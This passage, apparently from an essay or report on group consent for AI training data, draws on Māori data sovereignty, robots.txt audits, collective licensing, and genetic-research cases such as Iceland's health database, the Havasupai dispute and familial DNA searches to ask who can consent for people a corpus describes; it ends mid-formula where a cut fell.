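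Kevin Shedlock, a Māori computer scientist, states the underlying idea in The Spinoff's article: "Information about a whānau, hapū or iwi is inherently collective." A whānau is an extended family, and a hapū is a group of related families within an iwi. Genealogy is an example, because a person who publishes her own ancestry also publishes her cousins'.

Group permission can add a second safeguard without replacing individual consent. Te Hiku has both the contributors' consent and collective control. New Zealand's official guidance for businesses on data.govt.nz explains that many Māori see data as belonging to their whānau, hapū and iwi as well as to themselves. It also advises businesses to seek informed consent and to avoid training AI on Māori data without explicit permission.

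The CARE principles for Indigenous data governance (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) make a similar claim for Indigenous peoples generally. Garrido-Merchán describes them as asserting collective and not merely individual control. But they don't set out a procedure, so a community that adopts them still has to decide who exercises the authority and by what rule.

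A developer who wants permission from "Māori" might get different answers depending on whom it asks and whose model of ownership it follows. New Zealand has more than 100 iwi, each with its own dialect and knowledge. Karaitiana Taiuru has proposed five alternatives to Te Hiku's licence, arguing that discussions of Māori data sovereignty have relied on Eurocentric views of Māori society and neglected traditional Māori models of property.

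Enforcement is also difficult. Running Wolf, who works on AI for Native American languages, told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that a tribe's sovereignty extends only to work done within its borders. He said many communities refuse to work with a handful of large corporations. Refusing can keep a company from making new recordings with a community's help, but it can't remove what is already online. In November 2026, the Māori technologist Amber Craig was still objecting to AI systems that take Indigenous knowledge without consent (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*).

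### Website operators as proxies

For most of the web, the only recorded permission comes from the website operator, through its terms of service or robots.txt, the file of instructions for crawlers. The operator doesn't have to consult the people its pages describe, so it acts as their proxy, even though it didn't seek that role.

Operators began using this power against AI companies on a large scale in 2023. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues audited archived copies, from 2016 to April 2024, of 14,000 web domains that had supplied three widely used text corpora. They measured the share of tokens (words or parts of words) that came from sites whose robots.txt completely blocked the crawler of at least one AI developer or web archive. Across the corpora, this share rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% in April 2024. Among the largest sites, it rose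 from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year.

News sites, forums and social media accounted for most of the increase. People write about their friends and relatives on forums and social media, so the new restrictions probably kept some facts about people like Ana away from crawlers that obeyed them.

But the pattern of restrictions suggests that operators weren't thinking much about the people described on their sites. On the largest sites in one corpus, restrictions shut OpenAI's crawlers out of 25.9% of the tokens, Anthropic's out of 13.3% and Meta's out of only 4.1%. The people described on these sites probably didn't object to OpenAI six times as much as to Meta. Longpre and colleagues also found that sites' terms of service often contradicted their robots.txt files. They did not treat the earlier absence of restrictions as consent.

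The operator is an even worse proxy in image datasets. In their audit of CommonPool, Lee and colleagues estimated that about 122 million English-language samples carried some form of copyright notice. They also checked the robots.txt files of the domains that supplied the most images. Among images from sites whose file mentioned GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, 93.1% came from sites that shut it out completely. But people who download CommonPool's images don't normally identify themselves as GPTBot, so those rules don't stop them. A rule shutting out all crawlers would stop them if they obeyed it, but among images from sites with a rule for all crawlers, only 3.9% came from sites that shut everyone out.

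CommonPool also records the address of each image but not the page it appeared on. Of the samples from the top 50 domains, 27.1% had addresses belonging to content delivery networks, which store copies of files so that pages load faster, and 18.6% had addresses belonging to website-hosting services. The preference recorded for a picture of Ana at a wedding might therefore come from a company that stores files for the photographer's website, has no relationship with Ana, and may never have looked at the picture.

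A working group of the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, is developing clearer signals. It plans to let publishers attach AI preferences to content through robots.txt and the headers that servers send with each page. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) sets out the terms, but it was still a draft in September 2026. According to an IETF summary, an earlier attempt to finalise the work failed to reach consensus, and the group isn't building any technical means of enforcement.

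Even a perfect signal of this kind would record only the wishes of whoever publishes a file. A photograph of twelve people would carry one set of preferences, which might not match what any of the twelve wanted.

### Collective licences

Publishers have moved faster because they have content to sell. In December 2025 the RSL Collective (2025), a non-profit, announced version 1.0 of Really Simple Licensing, a standard for publishing licensing terms that software can read. Engadget's *Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and more are adopting a new licensing standard* lists options including free use, a subscription, payment for each crawl and payment each time an AI system uses the content in an answer. In written evidence to the UK Parliament, the collective explains that a site can stay visible in ordinary search while reserving or licensing its content for training. Ponsford (2026), in *Publishers to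 bill AI firms for unwanted scraping*, describes some publishers' plans to add search-only contracts to their websites' terms and to sue AI firms that scrape anyway and don't pay.

The RSL Collective, now the Internet Licensing Collective, announced Yahoo as its first licensee in November 2026. Guaglione (2026) reports in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model* that Yahoo pays a blanket fee to use members' content in Scout, its AI search engine. The fee depends on revenue, but the collective's co-founder, Doug Leeds, wouldn't disclose the amount. Seyfferth (2026) reports in *Yahoo Scout wird erster Kunde des Lizenzkollektivs ILC* that more than 3,000 media brands participate. WAN-IFRA (2026), an association of news publishers, reported in April that the collective charges no dues and planned to keep a percentage of the licence revenue.

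The deal shows that thousands of organisations can grant permission through a single contract, which is more than the data unions have achieved. It is weaker evidence that AI developers in general will sign such contracts, because Yahoo helped develop the standard. A forecast in Guaglione's article that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue comes from an economic model, not a signed deal.

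Who belongs to the collective also matters. Digiday reported earlier that a steering committee of publishers would draft the licensing agreement. The standard's early supporters include Reddit, Medium and wikiHow, whose users write much of the content. If a Reddit user describes her brother's chemotherapy, Reddit can set a price for the post. The user has at least accepted Reddit's terms, but her brother hasn't accepted anything, and the process has no step for considering him.

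Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) argues that licensing can't reach most of the content developers train models on, because deals mostly involve the largest developers and the largest rightholders. It proposes a collective payment mechanism for the European Union. That might be fairer to writers and photographers, but it would leave the brother in the same position, because he holds no copyright in his sister's post.

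### Models that already exist

A group that changes its mind after training has little power unless it controls the finished model. Te Hiku is in the best position because it builds the tools itself and can keep setting terms for their use. If a customer used them to track someone, Te Hiku could presumably cut off that customer's access without retraining anything. A consent assembly could seek similar power by making its approval conditional on how the developer uses the model. But Kyi and colleagues don't explain what should happen to models trained before an assembly met.

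Website operators can't withdraw from a dataset already in circulation. CommonPool came from the archive of Common Crawl, which obeys robots.txt. Lee and colleagues found about 353,000 sampled images from sites whose robots.txt files now mention Common Crawl's crawler, and 88.8% of these images came from sites that block it completely. They suspect the operators added the block after the archive had copied their pages. CommonPool still directs new users to those sites to download the images.

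A licence for AI search is easier to end, because a search engine that looks up articles to answer questions can stop doing so. Such licences may be becoming more common. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) describes a tracker of 99 deals in which training has become less prominent. Search licences give publishers more control over their work after they sign, but an article naming Ana may still reach a model whenever someone asks about her, even if it never enters a training corpus.

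## What happened when genetic research sought group consent?

Geneticists faced cases like Ana's long before AI developers did. Someone who gives a blood sample also reveals facts about parents, siblings and cousins who gave none. In the 1990s, some researchers began asking whole communities, as well as individuals, for permission. Their experience is the closest thing there is to a test of group consent for data that also describes other people.

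Genes support much firmer inferences than friendships do. If a mother and her child both give samples, and the child has a rare variant that the mother lacks, the father almost certainly carries it, even if he never gave a sample. If a woman carries a rare variant, each of her full siblings has about a 50% chance of carrying it too, and each first cousin about 12.5%. These probabilities follow from how people inherit DNA, so they stay the same even if relatives lose contact.

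The National Research Council's *Evaluating Human Genetic Diversity* (1997) says that researchers in older family studies recorded data about relatives who hadn't taken part, and dealt with any problems only as they arose. By the 1990s, American rules required researchers to plan for such problems. The council, which advises the US government, expected the risks to be greater for social groups than for families.

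### The Human Genome Diversity Project

In 1991 a group of geneticists led by Luca Cavalli-Sforza of Stanford proposed collecting DNA from peoples around the world, a plan that became the Human Genome Diversity Project. A 1992 workshop proposed sampling 25 people from each of 400 populations, according to the timeline in *Reflections on the Human Genome Diversity Project* (Ramachandran and Rosenberg, 2026). Each group of 25 would therefore represent an entire people, and any finding about them could affect how others saw the rest.

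The North American committee of the Human Genome Diversity Project set out rules for collectors in its *Proposed Model Ethical Protocol for Collecting DNA Samples* (1998), which covers individual and group consent separately. Under these rules, the project could refuse improperly obtained samples. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who worked on the project, defended a draft in Cultural Survival's *Genes, Patents, and Indigenous Peoples*. Under that draft, researchers would need informed consent from both the individuals and their community. The community would also set terms for commercial use, and contracts would bind later users of the samples to those terms.

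Greely argued mainly that a genetic finding depends on everyone in the study, including those whose samples turn out to lack the variant of interest. If each person bargained alone, researchers could make participants compete and deal with whoever asked for least. A collective decision also suited the way many Indigenous communities already ran their affairs.

*Defining the Subject of Consent in DNA Research* (Mitchell and Happe, 2000) describes how a team led by the anthropologist Morris Foster sought group consent from two Native American communities to study diabetes and prostate cancer. The researchers first surveyed members to learn how each community made decisions about health, then held public meetings about the proposed research. Both communities agreed only after changing the terms. The researchers altered how they drew and stored blood to respect religious beliefs, let community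 boards review their manuscripts, and promised to seek tribal permission before using the stored tissue again.

These results are encouraging, though the conditions were unusually favourable. Each community had recognised leaders, its members already worried about the illnesses being studied, and the researchers had time to renegotiate.

### Who speaks for a people?

Population geneticists study demes, which are populations whose members mostly have children with one another. A deme has no council to ask for consent. In *Groups as Gatekeepers to Genomic Research*, the bioethicist Eric Juengst (1998) argues that getting a deme's permission in advance is impossible in principle, because researchers don't know its boundaries until they have done the research. Algorithmic groups are much like demes in this respect.

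Juengst thought that asking a tribe or a nation instead would make things worse. People who share a genetic variant may live elsewhere and belong to several communities, so one community's permission doesn't cover them all. Asking a tribe also suggests that it is a biological unit, the idea behind much discrimination. In *Group identity and human diversity* (1998), Juengst recommended that geneticists stop using social groups as their units, and that individuals who cared about a group weigh its interests when deciding whether to take part.

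Allan Wilson, who had helped propose the Human Genome Diversity Project, wanted to sample one or a few people from each of many points on a map. The National Research Council noted that such a grid avoids many of the ethical problems, provided its squares are too large to single out any one people. The idea faded after Wilson died in 1991.

Mitchell and Happe reply that Foster's meetings seem to have countered the misunderstanding Juengst feared, because tribal leaders could stress that social and environmental factors mattered as much as genes for the tribe's health. That is a fair answer for those two communities, but it doesn't apply to the people Juengst was most worried about, who live elsewhere and never came to a meeting.

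Greely accepted that someone would have to decide what counted as the community, which could be an extended family, a village, a tribal government or everyone who speaks a language. He thought group consent was clearly right for Native American tribes but perhaps not for Irish-Americans. The National Research Council gives a harder example, the Nakanai of New Britain, an island in Papua New Guinea. Their name came from people who traded with them, and it covers several groups of villages with different languages and histories. The villagers identify themselves to one another by village and clan, so a researcher who asked "the Nakanai" for permission might be asking a group that its trading partners had defined.

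Members who live elsewhere may want to take part even when the community at home has refused. The council thought it "too extreme" to require both group and individual consent in every case. It said that if a community objected, researchers should tell volunteers why and let them decide. For samples that identify particular people, though, it recommended agreements with the community, the family and the individual, each of which could decline.

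Group consent in genetic research is still unsettled in practice. All of Us, a large American health study, had collected data from about 1,600 Native Americans by 2019. ASBMB's *For vulnerable populations, the thorny ethics of genetic data collection* reports that some of them lived in cities outside tribal lands, where researchers don't need a tribe's approval. A person in Phoenix can therefore provide information about relatives on a reservation whose council has refused consent.

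The Diversity Project never tested its own rules on a large scale, because it didn't get the federal money it needed. An encyclopedia entry, *Human Genome Diversity Project*, attributes this to the organisers' failure to deal with the ethical and political issues. Greely and two of the project's scientists, interviewed by Ramachandran and Rosenberg, also point to the reluctance of the officials running the Human Genome Project to share its budget. In 2002 the project released a panel of 1,064 cell lines, which researchers had assembled with money from their own laboratories.

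Some smaller studies still use double consent. *Picuris Pueblo oral history and genomics reveal continuity in US Southwest* describes a project that members of a Pueblo community in New Mexico started. After two years of consultation, the tribal council approved the study, and each living participant also signed a consent form. Agreement is harder to reach across many communities. *Ask the people* describes workshops on genomic research that Australian researchers held with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. The researchers found no consensus on whether to expect collective or individual consent.

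### Iceland's health database

Iceland's parliament decided for the whole country when it passed a law allowing a licensed company to gather data from the nation's medical records without asking patients. Under the law, which took effect in December 1998, people could opt out by notifying the Medical Director of Health. The company could also link the records to genealogical and genetic databases. In January 2000 the government gave the licence to Íslensk erfðagreining, the Icelandic subsidiary of deCODE Genetics.

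This kind of opt-out presumes that people who stay silent agree. That presumption is weakest for people too ill to deal with paperwork, whose medical records are likely to be among the most sensitive.

In February 2000, the guardian of Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir, then 14 or 15, wrote to Iceland's Medical Director because Ragnhildur wanted the records of her father, who had died in 1991, kept out of the Health Sector Database. The Medical Director refused a year later because parliament had not intended people to opt out for their dead parents. Ragnhildur sued, and the district court dismissed the case for lack of standing, according to Gertz in *An analysis of the Icelandic Supreme Court judgement on the Health Sector Database Act*.

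In *Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir vs. The State of Iceland* (2003), the Icelandic Supreme Court ruled in Ragnhildur's favor on appeal. It held that she could not use her father's right to opt out on his behalf, since that right had ended with his death. But she had a privacy interest of her own, because his records could reveal hereditary traits she might share, and the state had offered no expert evidence against this.

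The judges then asked whether the law protected that interest. They accepted that encryption could make identity numbers virtually unreadable, but the law didn't specify which other details to encrypt or leave out before the records entered the database. A person's age, town, marital status, education and job, together with a diagnosis, might identify them. Supervision by public agencies couldn't make up for the missing rules, because the law gave the agencies no definite standards to apply. The court therefore recognised her right to keep her father's records out.

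This is about as close as a court has come to recognising Ana's complaint, because the daughter objected to data about someone else on the ground that it would expose her. It also shows that a democratic decision with an opt-out can fail to respect an outsider's rights. But the father was dead and had left no recorded wish, so the judges didn't have to choose between his freedom and her privacy. If he had been alive and eager to contribute, her claim would have been a veto over his choice, much like the one Carl wanted over his twin. The order also covered only his records, although a later study, *The processing of health information*, reports that the Icelandic courts declared the legislation unconstitutional.

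When the court ruled, nobody had begun to compile the database, and the court noted some doubt that anyone would. deCODE went on working with volunteers instead.

### Genotypes of people who gave no sample

Volunteers' DNA was enough to estimate the genes of a large part of Iceland's population. In a technique called imputation, a cheap test reads selected positions in a volunteer's genome, and software infers the rest from the fully sequenced genomes of people with matching stretches of DNA. *Large-scale whole-genome sequencing of the Icelandic population* reports that deCODE used the full genomes of 2,636 Icelanders to impute variants into 104,220 people, or about 40 people for each full genome.

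deCODE can use genealogy to estimate the genotypes of volunteers' relatives. Its family database links 750,000 Icelanders over several centuries, according to a presentation by Holm (2022). In late 2012, the company asked Iceland's data protection authority to approve a study that would estimate the genotypes of 280,000 relatives, some of them dead, and link the estimates to hospital records such as prescriptions and surgery codes. Kaiser (2013), in *Pioneering Icelandic Genetics Company Denied Approval for Data-Mining Plan*, reports that none of these relatives had agreed to take part in the company's research.

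The authority refused in May 2013. Yandell's *Nordic Gene Study Requires Consent* explains that it ruled deCODE had to obtain these people's consent first. The volunteers' consent was not enough, even though the estimates came from their DNA. The regulator thus treated an inferred genotype as requiring permission from the person it described. The same approach to language models would require Ana's permission before someone estimated her diagnosis from her friends' posts and linked it to her medical file.

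The rule can keep people from learning that they are at serious risk of disease. Kári Stefánsson, deCODE's founder, wanted to warn people whose estimated genotypes showed such a risk, though they had never taken a test. Moody quotes him in *Should People Be Told Key Results Of Genetic Tests They Never Took?* as saying, "It's a crime not to approach these people." But some people would rather not know, and a company can't ask someone whether they want to hear about a dangerous mutation without revealing that it may have found one.

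### When individual consent missed a group's interests

Starting in 1990, members of the Havasupai tribe, who live in the Grand Canyon, gave blood to researchers from Arizona State University. They understood that the research was about diabetes, which was common in the tribe. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. The migration work contradicted the tribe's account of its origins in the canyon. Tribal members sued, and in 2010 the university settled, paying $700,000 to 41 of them and returning the remaining samples.

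The donors had signed broad consent forms that arguably covered the other studies. But *Ethical issues in Genetics Research* concludes that the consent process was probably inadequate, so the dispute isn't a clear example of valid individual consent failing to protect a group. It also notes that most ethics committees would have classed all this research as minimal risk. These committees look mainly at risks to the person giving the sample, and reusing stored blood doesn't physically harm anyone. Better forms would have helped the donors, but a finding about schizophrenia or inbreeding would still have affected the reputation of members who gave no blood.

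In 2010 a research team published genetic data from four San people in Namibia. Although the four had consented individually, San organisations complained that nobody had consulted them and that the published material contained details they found private and demeaning. In 2017 San communities in South Africa issued the San Code of Research Ethics, which asks researchers to respect the community as well as individuals, and to bring their proposals to San representatives before they start. The code isn't a law, so it depends on researchers, universities and funders choosing to follow it.

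Both peoples had organisations that could object, and groups without one are in a weaker position. Mitchell and Happe describe how geneticists searched stored samples that Ashkenazi Jews had given for Tay-Sachs screening, and reported that up to 1% of Ashkenazi Jews carried a mutation linked to breast cancer. The geneticists consulted the community only after publishing that figure. Thousands of people then volunteered for a follow-up study, so many might have agreed earlier if asked. But no council could have agreed on behalf of all Ashkenazi women, and an insurer could apply the figure to any of them.

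### Can a community's permission replace a person's?

International research ethics guidelines have fairly consistently required each participant's informed consent, even when the community has already agreed. CIOMS, which publishes ethical guidelines for health research worldwide, stated this rule in 1993 and kept it in its 2016 guidelines. A council of elders may decide whether researchers can enter a village, but it can't consent on a villager's behalf. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki similarly allows doctors to consult community leaders, but not to enrol a capable adult who hasn't freely agreed.

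The most important exception is a waiver of individual consent. Under the 2016 CIOMS guidelines, an ethics committee may grant one if the research would be impracticable without it, has important social value and poses no more than minimal risk to participants. A developer could try to argue that a training corpus meets the first two conditions. The third is harder, because a general-purpose model can later reveal things that nobody foresaw, and the Havasupai dispute gives reason for caution about how committees judge minimal risk. A waiver also isn't group consent, because the committee is allowing the research to go ahead without people's permission.

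Some studies also treat a whole community at once, such as a trial that changes a town's water supply. Residents can't opt out individually, so researchers seek permission from whoever has authority over the town. Group agreement came closest to replacing individual consent in CIOMS's 1991 guidelines for epidemiology, the study of disease in populations. The guidelines said that researchers who couldn't ask everyone might seek the agreement of a community's representative, chosen according to its own traditions. Even this assumed that the community had a way to choose a representative.

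### Finding people through distant cousins

The best measurement of how far relatives' data reaches came from commercial ancestry tests. In *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches* (2018), Yaniv Erlich and colleagues searched for relatives among 1.28 million people in the database of MyHeritage, where Erlich was chief science officer. About 60% of searches for people of European descent found a third cousin or closer relative. Third cousins share a pair of great-great-grandparents, and many have never heard of each other.

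Erlich and colleagues estimate that this kind of match to a cousin leaves about 850 candidates. Knowing where the person lives to within 100 miles, their age to within five years and their sex reduces the list to about 17. An investigator can then check those candidates against family trees and public records.

They also estimated that a database covering 2% of a population could provide a third-cousin match for nearly anyone in it. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a man has 200 third cousins and each has an independent 2% chance of being in the database:

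chance of at least one match = 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

If half of the people in the database withdraw, the chance falls only to 87%. The man would need nearly all of his cousins to refuse, and he doesn't know who most of them are. Ana's friends could help her much more by withdrawing, since one or two of them could undo the guess about her religion.

Police had already used such a search in April 2018 on GEDmatch, a public genealogy site, to identify a suspect in the Golden State Killer murders. In 2019 GEDmatch began excluding users from most police searches unless they opted in, but that year a Florida judge approved a warrant to search the whole database. A 2021 Maryland law requires a judge's authorisation for such searches and limits them to serious crimes.

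A breach at the testing company 23andMe exposed customers' data through their relatives' accounts. In 2023 attackers used reused passwords to break into about 14,000 accounts, then obtained information on some 6.9 million people through a feature that connects relatives. The company filed for bankruptcy in 2025, and a nonprofit led by its co-founder bought it. Customers could delete their data before the sale, but a customer's brother who had never taken a test had no data of his own to delete, even though his sister's file contained about half of his DNA.

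### How far the comparison with web corpora goes

The genetic cases match Ana's in the most important respect, because the person who supplies the data gives permission but the other people it describes are not asked. Group permission worked best when a researcher brought a definite plan to an organised group that could change or refuse it, as the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media can with its language tools. Geneticists had the same difficulty with people who merely share a variant as developers have with algorithmic groups.

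But Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir could point to a single set of records. Everyone knew whose records they were and why they mattered to her, and the state could leave them out. Ana can't list the posts that expose her, and some of them may not mention her. Leaving out her friends' posts would also limit what they can contribute about their own lives, a problem that doesn't arise with a dead man's medical file.

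Another difference is that a tribe can assess a study with a specific purpose, such as research on diabetes, whereas most uses of a general-purpose model are unknown when its developer trains it. The National Research Council rejected consent to unknown future uses of identifiable samples. Ethics guidelines have since accepted some broad consent for stored tissue, but they expect continuing oversight of each new use. Nobody reviews the uses of a general-purpose model one at a time.

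Refusal was also easier to enforce in genetics, at least before ancestry databases grew large. A researcher who wanted Havasupai blood had to go to the canyon and ask for it, and the tribe could refuse later researchers. An AI developer can download a public post about a Havasupai family without asking anyone, and the tribe may never find out.

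## Whom does group consent leave out?

Even when a developer asks a tribe or a data union for permission, the group can answer for only some of the people in its data. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, for example, 600 use the same social platform, and 400 of those users belong to a data union. The members vote 300 to 100 to let a developer train a model on their posts and contact lists. With exactly 75% in favour, the vote would meet even the threshold that Kyi and colleagues suggest for consent assemblies.

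### Counting the people in one town

Of the 400 adults who don't use the platform, 360 appear in someone's contacts. Sarigol and colleagues found that a platform could use such contact lists to guess a private trait of some people who hadn't joined. We therefore assume that the model can infer facts about 960 people, including all 600 users and these 360 non-users.

| Adults in the town | Number | Said yes in the union's vote | Average seats in a 100-seat assembly |
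|---|---|---|---|
| Union members who voted yes | 300 | 300 | 30 |
| Union members who voted no | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Users outside the union | 200 | 0 | 20 |
| Non-users in someone's contacts | 360 | 0 | 36 |
| Non-users in nobody's contacts | 40 | 0 | 4 |

Of the 960, 300 (31%) said yes. The other 660 are 100 outvoted members, 200 users outside the union and 360 non-users. The last 40 adults aren't entirely safe either, because anyone who describes one of them to the model can get a guess based on general patterns. The example is generous to the union, since few real unions could hope to sign up two thirds of a platform's users.

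Suppose the town instead fills a 100-seat consent assembly by lottery from all 1,000 adults. The assembly represents everyone in the sense that each adult had the same chance of a seat. Non-users, who had no vote in the union, get about 40 seats, and 26 of them voting together could keep approval below the 75% threshold. But if the assembly approves the training, only 75 to 100 of the 1,000 adults have personally agreed to it.

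Moving from the union to the assembly therefore increases the number of people with some say from 400 to 1,000, but reduces the number who personally agreed from 300 to at most 100. If an assembly of the same size decided unanimously for a country of 10 million adults, one adult in 100,000 would have personally agreed. That may be a fair way to make a decision, but very little of its authority comes from individual permission.

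### Outvoted members and outsiders

Suppose Emil is one of the 100 who voted no. He once described a manic episode on a forum for people with bipolar disorder, and the forum's archive is part of what the union is licensing. The union could let him hold back his own posts, but other members answered him, and a reply such as "Glad you're out of hospital, Emil" reveals much of what he wanted to withhold. Lovato and colleagues note that several people often "co-own" data in this way.

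Better design could close most of this gap. When someone opts out, the union could remove their posts along with any replies to them or quotations from them. But someone would have to find those replies and quotations, and the people who wrote them would lose part of their contribution. The union would also have less to sell, which would weaken its bargaining position. Another option is a rule that lets any fifth of the members block a licence. That rule would have stopped this licence, but it would also have stopped 300 people from licensing their own writing.

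The 200 users outside the union may be just as visible in its data. Suppose Priya uses the platform but never joined the union. A member tags her in a post about a street party, and another thanks her for making sure there was halal food. Neither post states her religion, but a model could make a reasonable guess about it.

Wider membership, the obvious remedy, would increase the share of people who agreed but also the number who were outvoted. If the union enrolled all 600 users and they voted in the same proportions, 450 would say yes and 150 would be outvoted. If it somehow enrolled all 960 people, 720 would say yes and 240 would be outvoted. The share of all 960 who agreed would rise from 31% to 47% and then to 75%, but the number outvoted would more than double. Outsiders would gain a vote, but some would then be in Emil's position. Enrolling people automatically would also weaken the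 union's authority, since they wouldn't have accepted its rules.

Non-users are harder to reach because they have no account through which the platform could ask them. A retired manager listed as a reference on one of CommonPool's résumés, for example, may never have heard of the dataset. Seats for non-users, as in the assembly, would give them influence over the general rule. Organisers would have to recruit from a population register instead of the platform's user list, which costs more but is feasible.

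But seats can't protect a particular non-user from a particular post. The 36 members who share Ana's position don't know that one of her friends has written about her seizures. To consult everyone the data describes, somebody would have to identify them all and find their current addresses. The resulting directory might threaten their privacy more than the training would.

### Groups that never meet and groups that disagree

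Suppose people who mention night shifts, a certain sleeping pill and payday loans on public forums also tend to write about gambling. A model can learn that association from their posts. A lender could then ask the model about an applicant who fits the description, whether or not they have ever gambled. The people who fit it have never met, and no union or assembly has brought them together.

An organiser could recruit a panel of people who match a risky profile like this one. But the organiser would first have to search for everyone who matches, which is the classification those people might object to, and would have to repeat the search for every other profile. An assembly could avoid these searches by ruling on kinds of inference, such as predicting for lenders who has an addiction. This is probably the best available design for algorithmic groups, though it works only for inferences that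 somebody has foreseen.

People who do belong to organised groups usually belong to several. Hong and colleagues found a CommonPool picture whose caption named a high school student attending a queer event. It came from a news article for which the student had given an interview and supplied the photo. The newspaper and the student's town might both approve its use for training, while a gay youth organisation and the student's church refuse. Each has some connection with the picture, and the idea of group consent includes no rule for choosing whose decision should count.

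When a person's groups disagree, the rule for settling the conflict can matter more than the votes. Suppose a person belongs to four groups, each with an independent 75% chance of approving. If one approval is enough, the chance that training goes ahead is 1 − 0.25⁴, or about 99.6%. If every group must approve, it is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. Real groups' decisions would be less independent, so the gap would be smaller. A developer would still have a strong reason to argue for requiring only one approval.

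Letting any refusal win protects people better, but a curator would need to know who belongs to which group, and corpora seldom include that information. Hong and colleagues examined 12.8 million samples and flagged only 142 that paired a full name with a religion, race or sexual orientation. Their search was limited and would have missed many others. Even so, a curator who wanted to honour a church's refusal would mostly have to guess who its members were. The alternative, letting people register their memberships, would create a list of the facts that some of them want to hide.

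### Children, the dead and people in other countries

The town's count left out everyone under 18. Yet Hong and colleagues found children's passports and birth certificates in CommonPool, as well as a picture of a child unconscious in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. Such pictures often came from news articles or blogs. The parents may well have agreed to the article, but that doesn't mean they agreed to have a model trained on it.

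Kyi and colleagues suggest separate assemblies for groups such as children. Teenagers could probably take part usefully, but a four-year-old could not, so a parent or guardian would have to decide. The parent may also have posted the child's picture, which would make it awkward for them to judge whether it should have been public. A child who objects on turning 18 may find that developers have been training on the picture for 14 years. A flat rule against using data about identifiable children would avoid these problems, but it might leave a medical model with less information about childhood illness.

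The dead can't vote either, and their data can expose the living. An obituary may mention that a man died of Huntington's disease, which is caused by a single faulty gene that each of his children has about a 50% chance of inheriting. The Icelandic Supreme Court recognised a daughter's interest in this kind of information, but she was the only relative making a claim. If the man's son runs a public memorial page and the son's sister wants it left out of training, a seat for "the family" doesn't settle which of them should fill it. A trustee could decide between them, but giving relatives or trustees control over the records of the dead would also let them suppress a good deal of history.

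People in other countries are a larger group than either. Hong and colleagues traced the addresses on the 168 résumés they had matched to real people. India and the United States were the most common countries, and a substantial number of the addresses were in the European Union. A citizens' assembly can include residents who aren't citizens, but it doesn't normally include people who live abroad. An American assembly that approved CommonPool would have decided for many job seekers in India.

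Each country could hold its own assembly, and curators could remove the data of residents whose assembly refused. This might work fairly well for résumés, although 10 of the 168 had no address. It would work much less well for forum posts, which rarely indicate where the author lives, let alone where the author's cousin lives. An international assembly would avoid the need to sort data by country, but no existing body has clear authority to convene one, and 100 seats would be very few to represent the world's population.

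### Data collected before the vote

Most of the résumés whose history the auditors could trace were online before 2022, so their owners uploaded them before most people had heard of generative AI. Any vote held now comes after developers have copied the data and often trained on it.

Taking a page down doesn't remove copies already made from it. When Hong and colleagues downloaded their sample in April 2025, 21.4% of the image links no longer worked. The dataset's table still contained the captions and web addresses, so someone who had removed a picture of a relative might have left a description of it behind. The researchers also found a military document showing an American's social security number. An account in that person's name had apparently posted it, but the copy in CommonPool came from a different site, so deleting the original post would not have removed that copy.

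Developers can apply later refusals to earlier data if they are willing to lose some of it. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes how the model's developers removed pages from existing web corpora if the sites had since blocked popular AI crawlers. This removed more text from the English data than from the data in other languages. A data union could ask for the same treatment of its members' old posts.

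This filter is still incomplete. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) applied the crawler rules of January 2025 to a large corpus of educational web text, which removed 8% of it. The share of documents containing a long passage that also appeared in the New York Times fell by only about a quarter, from 0.354% to 0.267%. Many of the remaining matches came from other sites that had republished the newspaper's articles. Filtering also raised the share of personal blogs in the corpus, presumably because bloggers block crawlers less often than news companies do. This is bad for people like Ana, because people write about their friends and relatives on blogs.

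The problem is worse once a model has been trained. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) explains that language models store information across their parameters, without direct links to the training data. Even if the developer paid to train a new model on a filtered corpus, anyone who had already downloaded the old one could keep using it.

### Why a refusal achieves less than a consent

If the union had voted no, the developer would have lost the posts of 400 people, along with any facts that appeared only in those posts. But it could still have learned which habits and medicines are associated with epilepsy from posts by people in the next town.

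Consent and refusal therefore fail in different ways. If the union consents, the developer gets the data and can draw inferences about 960 people, 660 of whom have not given permission. Members are entitled to withhold their own posts, but the union's refusal barely affects what a model can learn in general, because one other willing group can be enough to reveal the same pattern. If 20 similar towns each have an independent 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

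Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, call this problem the "tyranny of the minority". In their argument, a few people reveal both a sensitive fact and some ordinary facts about themselves. An analyst finds out which ordinary facts go with the sensitive one, then looks for them in everyone else. The more representative the willing people are, the less anyone else gains by refusing.

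Their example is the American retailer Target, which wanted to know which customers were pregnant. Some customers had signed up for its baby shower registry. Analysts compared these women's purchases with other people's, identified the distinctive ones, and searched for the same purchases in the records of customers who hadn't told Target they were pregnant. The women on the registry must have been a tiny share of Target's customers.

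"Tyranny" is a harsh word for what these women did, since they only wanted a registry and Target used their data to find out about others. Target also needed the other customers' purchase records, so its rule didn't work on a woman who paid cash at another shop. A person who leaves no such data can escape this kind of inference, unless other people provide it for her, as Ana's friends do.

Mühlhoff (2023) extends the argument to machine learning in *Predictive privacy*. If even a small percentage of Facebook's more than two billion users state their sexual orientation, the company has several million examples. It could use them to train a model that guesses the orientation of everyone else on the platform, including people who deliberately left the question blank.

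A standard formula from survey statistics shows how few volunteers it takes. If n randomly chosen people reveal whether they have some trait, and a proportion p of them have it, the estimate for the whole population has a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

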